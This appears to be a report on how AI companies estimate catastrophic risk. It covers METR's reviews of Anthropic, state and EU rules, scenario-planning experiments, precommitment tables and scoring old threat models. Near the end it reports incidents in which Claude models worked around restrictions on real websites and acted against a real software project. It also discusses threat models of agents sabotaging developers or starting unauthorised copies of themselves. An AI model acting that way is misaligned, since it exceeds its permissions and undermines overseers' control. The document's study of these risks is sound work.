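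An outside review can also expose a weak argument for a conclusion that may be true. Anthropic's February report concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR later published an updated review that anticipated revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR, 2026). An internal workshop could similarly have an outsider read the employees' reasons for their 4% estimate and ask which reasons they have checked.

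METR has also examined OpenAI's system for watching its own AI agents, and reported in October 2026 that the system had gaps.

Anthropic has since started working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to require such embedded evaluators at AI companies, along with risk assessments and audits. Embedded evaluators can hear concerns that never reach a report. But an evaluator who spends months with a team may come to share its assumptions, so it would be sensible to replace evaluators regularly.

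### Laws and voluntary commitments

The European Union's code of practice has the most detailed requirements for scenarios. Signatories must write scenarios for each major risk they identify, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity in numbers or words. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

The code also requires companies to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't yet reached. This encourages companies to run tests, because a red team can measure an ability much more easily than anyone can measure the chance of a catastrophe. Companies still need the scenarios to explain why a particular ability is dangerous.

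California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and assesses whether a model has reached them, as well as its approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Companies can choose their own assessment methods.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The risk of a fine may discourage companies from making useful promises, such as having eight experts write down private estimates before every launch, because a regulator can check whether they kept them. Almost any process would satisfy a promise of "appropriate expert input". Stelling and colleagues found many similarly vague phrases, such as "may consider"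 and "as appropriate", in the frameworks they scored.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The incident reports could eventually help companies estimate risk by giving them more real cases to compare with their scenarios.

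Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The White House has set much earlier deadlines, but the commitments are voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are set.

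Auditors could begin by asking each company for records of the scenarios used in its last risk workshop, each participant's separate estimates with the time each was written, and the decision that followed. They don't need to know the true probability of a catastrophe to notice that all the estimates were written after the meeting, or that the company kept no estimates.

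## Using the results in decisions and checking them later

After the exercise, the eight employees have a list of failures, an estimate of 9% and some practice at responding. These protect customers only if somebody changes the launch. But most of the game-development teams that held premortems kept the complicated designs they had listed as a danger. Other experiments show that scenarios can change people's decisions quite easily, though sometimes for the worse.

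### Experiments on scenarios and decisions

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes day-long workshops at three American transport agencies that were planning investments such as highways, rail lines and ports for the next 30 years. The participants, whose advice was going to be used, included company owners, transport executives and government planners. They first gave their recommendations alone. The researchers then gave each person one of three or four scenarios, chosen at random within each type of organisation. People with the same scenario discussed it, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future, and answered the original questions again. Later everyone saw all the scenarios and answered once more.

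At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgments after a single scenario. Where a group had voted an investment useful in its own scenario, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable to it, and where the group had voted it wasteful, 69% became less favourable. The experts' advice on what the port should do over the next 30 years, whichever future arrived, therefore depended partly on which scenario they happened to receive. Employees at the AI company will probably ask for filters on incoming messages if they are shown only a data theft, and for better backups if they are shown only a deleted database.

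The experts' average confidence was almost the same before the port workshop (0.811, where 1 is certainty) and after they had seen every scenario (0.814), although 198 of the 285 judgments in that comparison had changed. Phadnis and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with students, one in which scenarios lowered confidence and one in which they raised it. A company that recorded only how sure its employees felt could miss that most of them had changed their advice.

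None of the workshops had a control group. People who answer the same 15 questions twice on a seven-point scale will change some answers even without scenarios, so nobody can tell how many of the 288 changes the scenarios caused. The direction of the changes is harder to explain this way, but the experts had just voted in front of their group and may have wanted their answers to match their votes.

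In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% of the choices after the experts had seen all the scenarios. For the AI company, a flexible choice might be to launch with one customer and a permission it can withdraw within a minute. But the questionnaire described how the strategies differed in flexibility, which may have led some experts to choose more flexible ones. Flexibility also has drawbacks, and no one will know for decades whether it was worth it for these agencies.

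Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) invented the data for *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, so they could check their participants' decisions. They gave 68 business students graphs of 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets. Demand for each product varied at random around 125 units, with no trend. The students forecast the next week's demand and divided a production capacity of 750 units among the products. They were randomly assigned to see the graphs alone or with an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong language.

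| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The best possible plan for total sales, 125 units of each product, would have sold 696 units. Worse forecasts seem to explain the worse decisions, because the differences between the groups were no longer significant when the researchers substituted a computer program's forecasts and used the full capacity.

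For the steadier products, a final week 10 units above average raised forecasts by about 11 units among students without scenarios and by about 15 among those given an optimistic and a pessimistic one, although that week should have made no difference. Goodwin and colleagues think that students believed whichever scenario agreed with the latest week's demand and discounted the other. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence, yet students rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

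These scenarios contained no real information about demand, while employees reading a good risk scenario might remember that nobody has tested the backups. Students forecasting phone sales are also in a very different position from engineers judging a rare disaster. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on a balanced pair of optimistic and pessimistic stories. If the agent mishandled a request the day before the workshop, employees may find the pessimistic story more believable than they should, and after a month without problems they may find the optimistic one too believable.

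It might help to borrow a step from the transport workshops, where the groups compared their votes and looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. The eight employees could each divide 100 points among the possible safeguards, separately for the data theft, the deleted database and a scenario in which the agent works well. Choosing a safeguard that scores well in only one scenario means guessing that this scenario will happen.

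### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

A company can also limit the influence of the latest story by committing beforehand to what it will do. It should specify the observation that would change its decision, the action that would follow, the person responsible and the date. No experiment described here has tested such commitments on product launches. The argument for them is the same as the argument for deciding, before running a red-team test, what its result would mean.

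Suppose the AI company launches the agent on 1 March, with a person approving each action because the 9% estimate is above the 5% threshold. The head of product wants to know when the approvals can end. "When we're comfortable" is a poor answer, since by June the company may be comfortable mainly because the approvals are expensive.

Three months without serious harm would also be a poor test, because the approvals are there to prevent such harm. It would be weak evidence even if the agent had been working unsupervised. Suppose the employees think the six-month risk is equally likely to be 2% or 16%, which averages 9%. The chance of three months without harm is 99% in the first case and 92% in the second, so seeing no harm in that time should lower their estimate only to 8.7%.

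Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. Suppose the employees expect reviewers to block an average of one dangerous request in three months if the risk is 2%, and eight if it is 16%. Two blocked requests would lower the estimate to about 2.8%, which is below the threshold, but three would lower it only to about 6.5%. The company can therefore write a rule before launch that ends the approvals if reviewers block two or fewer requests in those three months and keeps them otherwise.

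The calculation assumes that near misses occur independently and rise in proportion to the risk of serious harm. The employees would have to defend these assumptions. It also assumes that reviewers are paying attention and not simply approving everything. To check this, the security team could plant a few harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many the reviewers catch.

The full set of commitments might look like this:

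| Observation | Action | Person responsible | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team can't restore a test database from backup within four hours | Postpone the launch until it can | Database engineer | 15 February |
| The agent follows more than 2% of the hidden instructions in a red-team test | Launch without permission to send email | Head of security | 22 February |
| Reviewers have blocked two or fewer dangerous requests | End the approvals | Head of product | 1 June |

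Management has to give these people the authority the table implies, because a database engineer can't normally postpone a launch. If nobody runs a test by its date, the company should treat it as failed. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid bad news will be to not run the test. Someone other than the head of product should count the blocked requests. The company can still change a commitment, preferably before anyone has seen the result, but it should write down the reason and keep the old version.

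### Anthropic's threshold and training delay

Anthropic has made a commitment of this kind about AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions under the company policy in force since July. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution is the cause.

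In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

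METR suggested that describing the factor as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which matters a great deal when the best guess is so close to the threshold.

METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. METR made a subjective judgment that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses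 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster.

Early in November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

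The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic act before the measurements were conclusive, which is useful for a risk that may grow quickly, but they also leave a lot to the company's judgment. When an estimate is this uncertain, a commitment could specify a probability as well as a factor. For example, the company could promise to act once it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that progress has doubled in speed. An estimate of 1.9 with a wide range would then be a reason to act, without any need to settle whether the true figure was two.

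METR, an outside reader, had pointed to this kind of development in May, when it criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR also found that the report had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. The new threshold may well be better, but anyone scoring the company's commitments needs to keep both versions.

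On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It moved the start from November to January mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model in research on improving future models.

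Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

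Those numbers come from one group's model and have wide ranges. They also don't measure security, which was Anthropic's main reason for the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. Judging that requires knowing which security test the company failed in November and has to pass in January, and the announcement doesn't name one.

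None of these accounts attributes the threshold decision or the delay to a premortem, scenario workshop or tabletop exercise. They mention expected progress, benchmark scores, interviews and a higher standard of safety. The decisions are therefore not evidence for or against catastrophe exercises.

### Scoring an exercise

To find out whether its exercises work, the AI company needs forecasting questions whose answers it can later check. A single disaster is not enough, because telling a 4% probability from a 9% one takes about 250 independent questions. Common events and larger disagreements require fewer questions: the same formula gives 84 if the true rate is 30% and two groups' estimates differ by 20 percentage points.

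The best questions come from the steps of the scenarios. The employees can't soon find out whether an agent will cause a disaster, but they can forecast how many of the next 200 hidden instructions it will follow, whether the database engineer will restore a backup within four hours, or how many dangerous requests reviewers will block in April. The answers arrive within weeks and help check the numbers the employees multiplied. Some of the answers should be reassuring, because otherwise an exercise that only made everyone more pessimistic would score well.

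Tests also go out of date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that models now score close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Employees who forecast another near-perfect score would nearly always be right and would learn nothing about their judgment. The commentary also notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the report. A Brier score can't be calculated from those words alone, so a company that wants to learn from its ratings should record a probability beside them, even if it doesn't publish it.

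Forecasts alone don't show what the exercise contributed. To find out, a company with 20 teams could randomly choose 10 to estimate the risks before the exercise and have the other 10 estimate them afterwards. All the teams would still get the training. The teams that estimate first should get the same documents and the same amount of time as the others. This design also avoids a weakness of the transport workshops, which asked people the same question twice.

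Twenty teams are enough to detect a large effect. If teams' estimates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of 1.8 points. A shift from 4% to 9% would then be almost three standard errors. With four teams in each group, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the same shift could easily be due to chance.

This comparison would show how far the exercise moved the estimates, and the scores on the short-run questions would show whether it moved them in the right direction. The company could add a second coin toss to decide which scenario each team receives. If teams that act out a data theft want to postpone the launch and teams that act out a deleted database don't, the decision depends on the choice of scenario. Management should know that before relying on one team's advice.

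### Checking old lists against the incidents of October 2026

A company can also keep its old lists of possible failures and compare them with what later went wrong. This takes little more than dated lists and an honest record of incidents. The simplest score is the share of incidents that were already on the list.

Two reports from October 2026 can be used to try this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a Claude model acted against a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July. Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal, and the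 institute reported no harm from its incident.

Two published threat models are old enough to count as predictions. The first, in Anthropic's summer 2025 pilot risk report, concerns models that act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It covered use both inside and outside the company, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The second comes from February and March 2026, when METR assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start a group of agents that keep running without permission.

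Both threat models covered the general problem of an AI agent acting on its own in ways nobody authorised. But they were about conduct that could lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent sabotaging its developer or setting up copies of itself. The October incidents were much smaller, such as an agent getting around a restriction on somebody's website. Whether the threat models get credit for anticipating the incidents therefore depends on how strict the scorer is.

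Anthropic's August 2026 report comes closer in some ways. Its table of contents includes harm from internal use, monitoring during training and evaluations, and sandboxing (running a model where it can't affect anything outside). But the report came out in mid-August, after the institute's test, so it can't count as a prediction of that incident. For later incidents, a scorer should check each of the report's specific pathways and ignore the broad headings.

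The report's categories could also make scoring harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, notes that the report's core threat models cover autonomy, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, but not cyberattacks. The institute's incident took place in a cybersecurity test, but the worrying part was what the model did on its own. A scorer who classed it as a cyberattack would record a miss, even though it might count as a hit under autonomy.

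The rule for merging duplicate entries in a premortem, which counts two failures as one if the same concrete measure would detect or prevent both, gives a more consistent test, but in this case the result depends on which measure the scorers choose. After its incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. That would prevent an agent under evaluation from acting on outside websites, but it wouldn't stop an agent already working inside the company from starting unauthorised copies of itself, so by that measure the October incidents were a new kind of failure. Monitoring that flags any agent working around a restriction might catch both, and by that measure METR's threat model had covered the October incidents. The scorers should therefore agree on the measure before they look at the incidents.

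Scorers who know what happened will tend to find it in the old list. To correct for this, the company could mix ten real incidents with ten invented ones, remove the names and dates, and ask people who don't know which are real to match them against the list. A list that matches seven real incidents and six invented ones is probably so broad that it would fit almost anything. If it matches seven real incidents and only two invented ones, the people who wrote it had some idea of what would happen.
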